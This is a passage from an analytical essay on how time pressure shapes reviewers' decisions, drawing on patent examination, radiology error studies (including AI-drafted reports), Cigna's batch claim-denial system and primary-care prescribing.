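Frakes and Wasserman ran a sharper test on drug patents in a later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020). A drug's first patent usually covers its active ingredient. Manufacturers then apply for secondary patents on features such as the dose or whether the drug comes as a capsule or a cream. The researchers expected a shortage of time to matter more for secondary patents, because an active ingredient's defined chemical structure makes searching easier.

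They compared patents that examiners granted shortly before and after a promotion. The share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points after each promotion. They found no such fall for patents on active ingredients. The effect on secondary patents was also weaker where the US examiner may have had access to a European search report on the same invention. Lighter supervision or general carelessness should have affected active-ingredient patents too, so these comparisons strengthen the case that having less time caused the fall.

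In 2010, the patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application, a change unrelated to promotion, and the measures of validity for secondary drug patents improved. This improvement is hard to attribute to the extra time alone, because that year the office also changed its appraisal plan and how examiners earn credit.

The study then estimated what would happen if examiners had 50% more time to review one year's applications for secondary drug patents. They would grant fewer of these patents, so cheaper generics would reach the market earlier, by a combined 16.9 years across all the affected drugs. The expected savings in litigation alone exceeded the cost of the extra hours, and the gains to consumers from existing drugs were far larger. But drug companies would earn less and might develop fewer new drugs as a result. Frakes and Wasserman say the overall benefit depends on how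 large that loss is.

### Is more time worth the cost?

Most patents never earn much or end up in court. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that it can therefore be cheaper to let courts deal with the few bad patents that matter than to examine every application more thoroughly. The blog Written Description raised this objection to the 2014 paper, adding that the best number of bad patents is not zero. Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that giving every examiner as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would save more in litigation than it cost in salaries. They estimated that it would also lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

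Wasserman told the Senate that doubling examination time would also save applicants money, because examiners would need 0.56 fewer rounds of review per application. At $2,500 a round and 430,000 applications a year, applicants would save $602 million a year. This assumes the cost of each round stays the same. More time might lead examiners to write more complex rejections that take lawyers longer to answer, though the median fee for an answer did not rise after examiners got the extra two hours in 2010.

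Not everyone accepts that the patents are bad. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) called the professors' conclusions about examination time "seemingly innocuous", but objected that the "bad patents" premise had harmed the US patent system. The objection is more to how people use the research than to the finding that examiners' decisions change with the time they have.

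According to GAO, the patent office says that extra time brings diminishing returns and that its surveys show applicants are satisfied with current quality and speed. Another hour can be worth its cost even if it helps less than the one before, so diminishing returns do not show whether examiners have enough time. Applicants are also poor judges of false approvals, because they receive the patents while their competitors bear much of the cost.

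Examiners gave a different account to GAO, which held six focus groups with nearly 50 of them, chosen at random. In most groups, examiners said they often did not complete a thorough search for earlier documents because they ran out of time. Some thought they would probably find more relevant documents if they had longer. They also described applicants who rewrote their claims after the first rejection, so that the examiner had to assess what was nearly a new application in the few hours allowed for a final decision.

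Examiners can ask a supervisor for more time, but all six groups said it was hard to get. One called asking for it "a cardinal sin". Every group also described working unpaid or during paid leave to meet the quota. If senior examiners do this more than junior ones, the time they actually spend falls by less than their official hours do, and the 2017 study understates the effect of each lost hour. GAO did not measure how common this is. Examiners stand to gain from saying they need more time, but their account of shortened searches fits the fall in obviousness rejections that Frakes and Wasserman found in the records.

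The office increased examination time by about 9% on average after a review in 2019. It says the number of office actions that broke a patentability rule then fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in 2023. If the extra time caused even part of this fall, examiners still had room to improve with more time. But the office had no comparison group, and it also introduced new search tools and a new appraisal plan during those years. GAO found that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of the added time.

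### The fiscal 2026 appraisal plan

In October 2025, the office introduced an appraisal plan that asks examiners to produce more and supervisors to check more.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output needed for a "fully successful" rating | 95% | 100% |
| Output rated "unacceptable" | below 88% | below 90% |
| Grade factor at GS-15 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| In-depth reviews by a supervisor, per examiner per quarter | at least 2 | at least 4 |
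| Weight of output and of quality in the overall rating | 30% each | 40% each |

Supervisors must now also check the first decision on every application from examiners with signing authority before the office sends it out. This shorter review covers the main claims and any others the examiner intends to allow. Examiners must take up their oldest case every two weeks, which limits how long they can put off a difficult one.

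With the 31.6-hour base time for AI applications, a GS-14 examiner who only just met the old standard had 24.6 hours per application and now has 23.4, a cut of 5%. At GS-15, the higher factor reduces the time from 24.6 hours to 21.8, a cut of almost 12%, which is about as large as the cut that comes with a typical promotion. If examiners respond to a given percentage cut as they did in the 2017 study, the grant rate would rise by about 1 point at GS-14 and 2 to 4 points at GS-15. Examiners who already exceeded the new standard would have no reason to change.

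The added reviews may prevent some of these extra grants, but supervisors also have limited time. A supervisor with 12 examiners must now complete at least 48 in-depth reviews a quarter instead of 24, on top of the new checks.

The patent-law blog Patently-O reported that the changes were easier to make because examiners had lost their union rights the month before. Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* that some examiners predicted patent quality would suffer. Comparing grant rates before and after the plan could not test that prediction, because time and supervision changed together. Comparing GS-15 with GS-14 examiners would be more informative, because both groups received the same additional reviews but the GS-15 examiners lost more than twice as much time.

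## Radiologists: reading speed, shift volume and missed findings

The evidence on radiologists comes from a few small experiments and from hospital records, which show more errors on busy shifts. The records are easy to misread, because busy shifts include more scans, and so more chances for error, and because difficult scans take longer to read. Researchers cannot study radiologists the way Frakes and Wasserman studied patent examiners, because radiologists have no official time budget that changes on a known date.

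### What counts as a reading error

*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes perception errors, in which a radiologist overlooks a finding, from interpretation errors, in which the radiologist sees it but misjudges it. In one case, a brain scan for multiple sclerosis also showed an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, which the radiologist did not report. In another, the radiologist saw an aneurysm but mistook it for a different malformation. Of 254 errors collected at one US hospital, 190 (75%) were perception errors. Eye-tracking research divides missed abnormalities into those the radiologist never looks at, those they look at too briefly to recognise, and those they look at for a long time but dismiss.

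Many US hospitals record errors with RADPEER, a scoring system from the American College of Radiology. A second radiologist rereads the scan and gives the report a 1 for agreement, a 2 for an understandable miss or a 3 for a miss that most radiologists would have avoided. They add "b" if the difference probably matters to the patient's care and "a" if it probably doesn't. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers a hospital where every score of 2 or 3 went to at least two more radiologists, who agreed on a final score.

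### Reading at double speed

According to the trade publication Health Imaging, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey tested whether pressure to read more scans harms accuracy. They chose 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them by difficulty. After timing five radiologists at their normal pace, they gave each one 12 scans to read at that pace and 12 of similar difficulty to read twice as fast. The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed.

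The researchers set the reading speed and assigned the scans at random, so the result is not due to radiologists slowing down for hard cases. This makes the experiment better evidence of cause and effect than hospital records, but it is very small. Assuming the 120 readings are independent, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. Four of the five radiologists did worse at the higher speed. If speed made no difference and each was equally likely to do better or worse, at least four would do worse about one time in five.

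The experiment also provides little evidence about milder pressure, because it had radiologists double their speed, which few have to do overnight. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya asked for a larger study at several hospitals, with scans more like an average workload. In *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, published by Radiology Business, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin complain that many papers on speed use only a few readers and scans, which is acceptable in a pilot study but a poor basis for claims about all radiologists.

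How much extra time helps also depends on how obvious the finding is. In laboratory tests with chest X-rays, radiologists missed more cancers with at most one second to view the image than with at least four. In some of these tests, they did no better with unlimited time than with four seconds. They nearly always noticed obvious cancers in a quarter of a second, but sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked.

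### Busy shifts

Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues searched seven years of quality records at a US academic hospital for errors by neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain, spine, head and neck (*Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, 2023). Shifts with an error averaged 46.6 examinations, compared with 34.1 for shifts without one.

Most of this gap would exist even if radiologists were equally accurate on every shift. A shift with 60 examinations offers three times as many chances of an error as a shift with 20. If a hospital ran equal numbers of both, the average shift would have 40 examinations. But three-quarters of the errors would fall on the busier shifts, so the average shift with an error would have 50. More generally, if every examination carries the same small risk,

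average volume of shifts with an error ≈ *m* + *s*²/*m*,

where *m* is the average volume of all shifts and *s* is its standard deviation. Most shifts had no recorded error, and their volume had a standard deviation of 18.6. Using their figures, the formula gives 34.1 + 18.6²/34.1, or about 44. That leaves only two or three of the 12.5 extra examinations for reduced accuracy to explain.

The error rate per examination avoids this problem. Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) calculated it from 643 errors at the same hospital, dividing the shifts in three ways.

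| Grouping | Examinations in the shift | Detected errors per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 26 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 |
| Three groups | 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 |
| Four groups | 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 |

The rate was higher on busier shifts, except the very busiest, which were too rare to give a reliable figure. The paper overstates the effect twice. It calls the rate at 67–90 examinations (3.03) "226% higher" than the rate at 19 or fewer (1.34), but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. It also says that limiting shifts to 19 examinations could cut errors by 57%, but a fall from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 is a cut of 43%.

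The cut-offs between the groups are less reliable than the general trend, because Ivanovic and colleagues tried the possible cut-offs and kept the most statistically significant ones, which tends to exaggerate the differences between groups. The middle group in the three-way split was not reliably worse than the lowest. The hospital also detected only a fraction of its errors. Its overall rate was 0.24%, while the paper cites 2 to 6% for major errors in radiology generally. The undetected errors would distort the comparison only if a radiologist's colleagues were more or less likely to notice an error from a busy shift.

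Shift volume also doesn't measure reading speed, because shifts lasted from 6 to 12 hours, and 26 examinations in 12 hours is half the pace of 26 in six. The paper did not adjust for shift length or for how hard the scans were. It suggests that busy shifts include more simple scans. If so, the true effect of volume would be larger than the table shows. The radiologists did read scans in chronological order, so they could not leave the hard ones for a colleague.

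A third study by the same group, described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, made a fairer comparison. It compared 564 examinations that had an error with 1,019 that did not, matched by radiologist and type of examination. The shifts averaged 50.0 examinations for those with an error and 45.4 for those without. Both figures are high because busy shifts contribute more examinations, and 45.4 is close to the 44 that the formula predicts. The gap of 4.6 supports a real effect of volume, but a much smaller one than the contrast between 46.6 and 34.1 implies. The odds of an error were also 69% higher at weekends, after adjustment for the other factors.

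Kasalak and colleagues at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands found 49 CT reports that a radiologist had later corrected, then measured how much work the person who made the error had done that day. On average it was 121% of that person's usual output, according to Allegretto, in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* Because the study compared each radiologist with their own average, the result can't be explained by the hospital's busiest radiologists being its least careful. But radiologists read more scans on busy days, so they have more chances to make an error even if the risk per scan stays the same. If a radiologist's daily output typically varied by 46% around its average, equal risk per scan would produce the same 121%. In 15 of the 49 cases, the radiologist had done less work than usual.

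Doctors in training may be more vulnerable to heavy workloads. Radiology Business reports a study in which residents had nearly three times the odds of a miss on higher-volume shifts. At another hospital, the more junior residents did significantly worse on busier nights.

### Why slow readings can contain more errors

In the matched comparison, radiologists spent an average of 16.3 minutes on the examinations they got wrong and 14.8 minutes on the others, which seems to contradict Sokolovskaya's experiment.

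Difficult scans can produce this pattern even if rushing always increases errors. Suppose half of all scans are easy, take 10 minutes and have a 1% error rate, while the other half are hard, take 20 minutes and have a 5% error rate. The average scan takes 15 minutes, but scans with errors take 18.3 minutes on average, because five of every six errors are on hard scans. Spending less time on either kind could still cause more errors. Matching scans by type of examination does not solve this, because one brain MRI can be far more complicated than another.

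The researchers' measure of time adds to the problem because it counts all the minutes since the radiologist finished the previous report, including phone calls and other interruptions. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that complexity and interruptions may explain the longer times. In a smaller comparison in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT reports with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average and those without took 25.0. With only 27 CT examinations and widely varying times, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of several minutes. None of these findings shows that a radiologist would do better by speeding up, or that reading time makes no difference.

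Patel and colleagues found that radiologists read 6.0 cases an hour on shifts when they overlooked a finding and 5.0 on shifts when they misjudged one. Overlooked findings also came later in the shift, after about 23 cases rather than 18. In the hospital records from 2014 to 2020, Ivanovic and colleagues likewise found higher volumes on shifts with overlooked findings than on those with misjudged ones, 49.5 examinations against 43.3. A busy shift offers more chances for both kinds of error, so unequal chances alone would not explain the difference. The likely reason is that hurried radiologists search less thoroughly. But MRI scans, which have many more images to evaluate, also produced a larger share of misjudgements than CT scans did. Shifts with many MRI scans could therefore be slower and have more misjudgements even if haste played no part.

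### Long shifts and nights

The largest study of shift length is *Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, by Tarek Hanna and colleagues. It covers 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, and reports 4,294 major errors, a rate of 0.15%. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This gap is no evidence that busier radiologists were less accurate, because shifts with more examinations have more chances for an error. Given the standard deviation of 60 examinations per shift, shifts with an error would average about 121 even if every examination carried the same risk.

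Shifts with an error lasted 8.97 hours on average and shifts without one 7.98, according to Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error*. If radiologists read at a steady pace, longer shifts contain more examinations, so shifts with an error would average about 8.9 hours even if every examination carried the same risk. Hanna and colleagues also report that errors peaked between the 10th and 12th hours of work, which would be better evidence of fatigue because the average shift was over by then. However, their summary gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift at which errors occurred, while Health Imaging gives it as the length of the shift. The peak may therefore reflect the length of shifts with errors more than when the errors happened.

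*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) has a stronger design. Senior doctors at one hospital reviewed all 10,090 abdominal and pelvic CT scans that 32 fellows, radiologists in further specialist training, had read alone outside normal hours. The fellows made clinically important errors in 2.0% of daytime readings and 3.0% of night readings. The rate also rose during the night, from 2.5% in the first half of an assignment to 3.7% in the second. Because these are rates per scan, differences in the number of scans read do not distort them. Haste is unlikely to explain the increase, since the fellows had less work at night, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*. Tiredness or the body clock is a more likely cause, although patients scanned at night may also be sicker.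 Ten of the 32 fellows did no worse at night than by day.

Night work seems to affect accuracy more on complicated scans. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, analysed 5.9 million readings from a remote-reading company. The rate of major discrepancies rose from 0.15% in the daytime to 0.23% overnight for advanced examinations, but only from 0.13% to 0.14% for common ones.

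Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern at a hospital in Shanghai. Their paper, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, covers 8,338 emergency reports by junior radiologists. Senior colleagues corrected 28.9% of reports from the first part of the day shift and 22.2% from the rest. At night, the share fell from 22.9% before 2 a.m. to 19.0% afterwards. The workload also fell, from 30 reports an hour to 10 in the second half of the night, so a slower pace may have outweighed fatigue. But the senior radiologists checked the reports during their own shifts, and may have corrected fewer mistakes if they were tired too. The correction rate is far above Hanna's 0.15% because seniors checked every report and counted any change that could affect care or cause controversy.

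Tests with known answers are less open to this objection. According to the review *Errors in Radiology*, Krupinski and colleagues found that radiologists were worse at detecting fractures on X-rays and nodules on lung CT scans after a long working day. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of five sets of test readings. Late in the session, sensitivity fell in two of the sets, and in two the readers wrongly flagged fewer healthy patients. A rising decision threshold, like the drift among Fysh and Bindemann's students, would produce both changes. The largest effect occurred when readers had 100 chest CT scans and limited time for each. Short sets of 27 to 50 mammograms showed no such decline.

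### The case for a cap

Ivanovic and colleagues want hospitals to limit neuroradiologists to between 19 and 26 examinations a shift. They point out that the American College of Radiology has no such guideline, while its British and Japanese counterparts do. The British guideline allows up to six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex, and the Japanese one allows four. Over nine hours without a break, these limits permit 54 ordinary examinations in Britain and 36 in Japan. Frank Lexa, an official at the American College of Radiology's leadership institute, has proposed national rules that would cap shifts at 10 hours and set an hourly limit for each type of case, according to Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits*.

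In 2022, a group of radiologists and vision scientists reviewed the research and concluded that it could not justify any particular limit on workload. They accepted that heavier workloads must reduce accuracy at some point, but argued that nobody knows where that point is and that it varies by radiologist and type of scan. Some radiologists read quickly and accurately, and a reader forced to slow down may start to doubt correct findings or report things that are not there.

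The reviewers also objected to limits that come from court cases. In a 2020 case, a lawyer used keystroke records to argue that a radiologist had spent only half a second on each image of a head and neck CT. The reviewers calculated that a typical American radiologist in private practice, reading about 34 CT scans a day with 679 images each, has 0.86 seconds per image after interruptions and breaks. Radiologists scroll through these images as if watching a film, and thinner slices produce more images of the same body part, so time per image is a poor measure of care.

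The reviewers' other example was New York's 80-hour weekly work limit for doctors in training. Its designer later wrote that he had worked it out "on my porch", and a meta-analysis of such limits found no uniform benefit to patient safety. This is a reason not to expect too much from a round-number limit, though limits on weekly hours differ from limits on scans per shift.

The 2024 error rates partly answer this objection, because they show risk per examination rising with volume at one hospital, but they do not identify a safe limit. A department that averaged 34 examinations a shift would need at least 31% more shifts to read the same number under a cap of 26 per shift. If the whole difference in the table is due to volume, moving 1,000 examinations from busy shifts to quiet ones would prevent about one detected error. If hospitals detect only a tenth of errors, it might prevent ten errors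 in total. Without extra staff, the cap would leave scans unread, and a delayed diagnosis can harm a patient as much as a missed one.

A hospital could test a cap directly by applying it on randomly chosen days, then having other radiologists reread a random sample of scans from days with and without the cap, without knowing which days the scans came from. It would also have to record how long patients waited.

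### Reading faster with AI drafts

Hospitals short of radiologists are also trying to shorten each reading. In newer systems, an AI model drafts the report and the radiologist corrects it. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at an American hospital group reported this way in normal practice. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160. The radiologists' colleagues reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had used AI and found no difference in accuracy.

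Radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of an equal number from before the system was introduced. With so few corrections, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about half the previous rate to double it. The study also compared two periods instead of assigning drafts at random, although colleagues who did not use the system worked at the same speed in both periods.

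The evidence on safety is weaker for larger time savings. Among radiologists who tested *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that drafts CT reports, self-reported average time fell from 26.3 minutes to 13.1. Time was also halved in Sokolovskaya's experiment, but here the software does some of the work. The paper leaves accuracy and safety to a separate evaluation.

AI drafts can improve accuracy as well as speed. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a study in which drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 seconds to 19.8. The radiologists also detected several abnormalities more often, including a widened space between the lungs, which they caught in 90.8% of cases with drafts and 84.3% without. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated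 chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's scans separately, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports written with AI scored slightly higher for quality and for agreement on a scale based on RADPEER. Because both reports covered the same patients, case difficulty cannot explain the difference.

In another study in the systematic review, covering 18,680 chest X-rays, AI support cut reading time from 13.1 seconds to 10.8 when the software found nothing, but saved no time on X-rays with findings. Radiologists in a mammography programme likewise spent a median of 16 seconds on images that AI had tagged as normal and 30 on unclassified ones, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Reading these images faster is sensible if the software rarely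 misses anything, but when it does, radiologists spend the least time on the images that most need a second look.

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports that in one large study of chest X-rays, reviewers identified missed findings in 18.5% of evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of evaluations of radiologists' reports. The software and the radiologist may miss different findings, so a careful editor could still catch many of the software's omissions.

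*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a test in which three radiologists read 20 chest CT scans with draft reports, half of which contained one to three planted mistakes, including false findings and omissions. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. Because only ten drafts were faulty, the trial can test the method but cannot give a precise estimate of how often radiologists catch such mistakes.

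## Why hurried reviewers drift toward the decision that takes less work

Hurried patent examiners grant weaker patents, and hurried radiologists overlook findings. Both errors are false approvals, but haste does not favour approval in every queue. For each verdict, the reviewer must look for reasons, write them down and deal with anyone who objects later. The low-effort decision is the verdict that involves the least work and trouble overall, and a shortage of time makes it more attractive, whether it is approval or rejection.

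### Running out of time to find a fault

Suppose a reviewer searches each item for a reason to reject it and approves the item if the search finds none. If every further hour of searching has the same chance of turning up a fault that is still hidden, the chance of finding it within *t* hours is

1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ

where *k* measures how quickly faults turn up. If a share *p* of items are faulty and the reviewer never rejects a sound one, then

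approval rate = 1 − *p*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ).

The table shows the results when 30% of items are faulty and *k* is 0.1, which means the reviewer has roughly a one in ten chance of finding a given fault in the first hour.

| Hours per item | Faults found | Approval rate | Faulty items approved, per 100 items | Faulty share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 71% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 20 | 86% | 74% | 4 | 5% |
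| 10 | 63% | 81% | 11 | 14% |
| 5 | 39% | 88% | 18 | 21% |

Cutting the time from 20 hours to 10 raises the approval rate from 74% to 81%, and all the extra approvals are faulty. The reviewer's standard has not changed, since they still reject every item in which they find a fault. The patent study by Frakes and Wasserman fits this pattern, because the extra patents that examiners granted when they had less time were much weaker than the rest.

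In the model, extra time also has diminishing returns. Going from 10 hours to 11 catches about one more fault per 100 items, while going from 20 to 21 catches 0.4 more. Real faults vary more than the model assumes. Radiologists see some tumours in a quarter of a second and miss others however long they look. The more faults of these two kinds a queue contains, the less its approval rate will depend on time.

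### When writing up one verdict takes longer

Haste can also change the verdict after the search is over. Suppose the reviewer has finished looking and thinks there is a chance *q* that the item is faulty. Let *A* be the cost to the reviewer of a false approval, *R* the cost of a false rejection, *w* the extra minutes that a rejection takes, and *v* the value of a minute. Approving has an expected cost of *qA*, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*R* + *vw*. The reviewer does better to reject when

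*q* > (*R* + *vw*) / (*A* + *R*).

Suppose a reviewer dislikes approving a faulty item or rejecting a sound one as much as losing an hour on a busy day, and a rejection takes half an hour longer to write than an approval. On a quiet day the reviewer has the extra half hour to spare and rejects anything more likely than not to be faulty. On a busy day the reviewer has to take it from other items, and rejects only when the chance of a fault exceeds 75%. At that point the expected loss is 45 minutes either way, because rejecting carries a 25% chance of losing an hour plus the extra half hour of writing. If a rejection instead took half an hour less than an approval, the busy reviewer would reject any item with more than a 25% chance of a fault.

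In signal detection terms, an unfinished search weakens discrimination, while the extra writing that one verdict requires raises the threshold for choosing it. The experiments on headlines and passport photographs found mostly weaker discrimination under time pressure. But participants could give either answer equally quickly, so those results are weak evidence about whether thresholds move in offices where one verdict needs a page of reasons and the other needs only a signature.

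Hurried reviewers drift toward the decision that means less work for themselves, even if it causes problems for others. A bad patent may cost an industry millions in litigation, but the examiner who granted it pays none of that. Later work affects the choice only if the same reviewer has to do it, such as answering an appeal.

### Where refusing is cheaper

US patent law makes granting the default, because the examiner has to state a ground for rejection. Other queues put the burden on the applicant. If a reviewer refuses every claim unless they find proof that it is valid, the model runs backwards:

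approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ).

With the same numbers, cutting the time from 20 hours to 10 lowers the approval rate from 61% to 44%. Out of every 100 items reviewed, the reviewer wrongly rejects 26 sound ones, up from 9. The change is larger than before because 70% of items are sound, so a shorter search leaves more of them unproven.

Time pressure should increase approvals in queues where approving takes less work, and rejections in queues where rejecting does. The easier decision may also change during a single case. A patent examiner close to a deadline can issue a hasty first-round rejection and postpone the harder work, even though granting takes less effort over the life of the application.

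A good test would compare decisions on similar items before and after a change in the amount of work needed to reach one of the verdicts, and would check those decisions against more reliable answers. Evidence from insurance, medicine and content moderation only partly meets this standard.

### Insurance claims: making a denial cheap

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, made denials much cheaper with a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica published an investigation into the system with The Capitol Forum in March 2023. Many US states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review a claim before it is rejected on medical grounds. Normally, staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a company doctor reviewed it. Former executives said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, paying the claim cost less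 than denying it, so Cigna paid.

Cigna's PXDX system made denial the decision that took less work. The system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it isn't, the system flags the claim, and company doctors sign the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. According to company records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

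At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

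In 2014, Cigna was considering whether to add a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PXDX list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. Cigna estimated in an internal presentation that listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost $200 per denial, refusing those claims one by one would have cost about $3.6 million, more than it saved. Denying claims in batches made refusal profitable, and Cigna added the test to the list.

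Few patients created further work by appealing. Cigna estimated that 5% would contest a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, contested one for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding a deficiency requires a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary. Cigna eventually paid, but many people would pay the $350 themselves to avoid such a process.

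*AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) describes a lawsuit against Cigna alleging that patients who appealed denials won about 80% of the time. If that figure and Cigna's estimate that patients appeal 5% of denials are both right, appeals overturned about 4% of all denials and upheld 1%. Appeals provide no information about the other 95%. Some reversals may also have followed new information from the patient's doctor, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the first decision was wrong on the information then available.

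#### Cigna's reply

On a fact page about PXDX, Cigna rejects ProPublica's description. It says that the process speeds up payment, covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The check happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. Doctors' offices can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and in-network offices should not bill patients for denied claims. Cigna adds that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to employers and other clients.

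The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's numbers. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the system checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million without a doctor's involvement. This benefited the people who were paid quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors reviewed the claims that the software flagged, when they were supposed to catch its mistakes. ProPublica also reported that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. Such a scorecard rewards speed, and denying a claim was the faster decision under PXDX.

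#### The litigation

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance policies said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because doctors operated the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), ruling that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the policies.

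The court ruled on what the policies promised before hearing the evidence, at a stage when judges generally assume that the plaintiffs' account is true. The court also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the policy terms that entitled them to payment. For three of the six plaintiffs, Cigna provided evidence that their claims had never gone through PXDX, and the patients offered none to the contrary.

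In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties then asked the court, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), to let the patients file their request for class-action status by 29 October. The schedule then in force set the trial for November 2027. A second lawsuit over PXDX is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses and much of their evidence.

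The lawsuits may establish how long Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. Finding out how many denials were wrong would require reviewing patients' records for a random sample of denied claims. Without such a review, the Cigna case is good evidence that an insurer refuses more claims once refusing them takes little work, but it is weak evidence of how often those refusals are wrong.

#### Adjusters and their caseloads

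Most insurance claims go to adjusters, who investigate a claim and decide what to pay. Which decision takes them less work probably depends on the size of the claim. Paying a small claim closes the file, while refusing it requires an explanation and may start a dispute. An adjuster may need someone else's approval to pay a large claim, so paying it would take more work than asking the claimant for another document.

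There is little evidence on why hurried reviewers drift toward the decision that takes less work. In Claims Journal's *Advocacy-Based Models, Analytics Highlight Best Practices Used by Successful Workers' Comp Firms* (2016), several heads of claims departments put the ideal caseload at 100 to 120 files per adjuster, depending on how complex the files are. This is an opinion based on experience, and it does not show how many more mistakes an adjuster makes with 150 files than with 100. Vermont's legislators asked the state's insurance regulator, the Vermont Department of Banking, Insurance, Securities and Health Care Administration, to report on whether to cap the caseloads of adjusters who handle workplace injuries. To base such a cap on evidence, a regulator could assign files to adjusters at random, vary the number each one carries, and have others re-examine a sample of both payments and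 refusals.

### Doctors' visits: the quick prescription

Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold can also take a doctor less time than explaining to a patient who expects one why it would not help. Most colds come from viruses, which antibiotics do not treat. If we count each prescription as an item to approve or reject, a needless antibiotic is a false approval, and time pressure should make it more common.

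Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, using 8.1 million visits to 8,091 US primary care doctors in 2017. They measured the length of each visit from time stamps in electronic records and compared each doctor's longer visits with the same doctor's shorter ones, adjusting for the patient's age, insurance, number of diagnoses and other characteristics. The patent study similarly compared each examiner with the same person at other grades.

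The study covered three kinds of doubtful prescription: antibiotics for upper respiratory infections, opioids together with benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) for pain, and drugs that guidelines advise against for people aged 65 or older.

| Prescription | Share of relevant visits | Change per extra minute | Change over 10 extra minutes, relative to the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a respiratory infection | 55.7% | −0.11 points | −2% |
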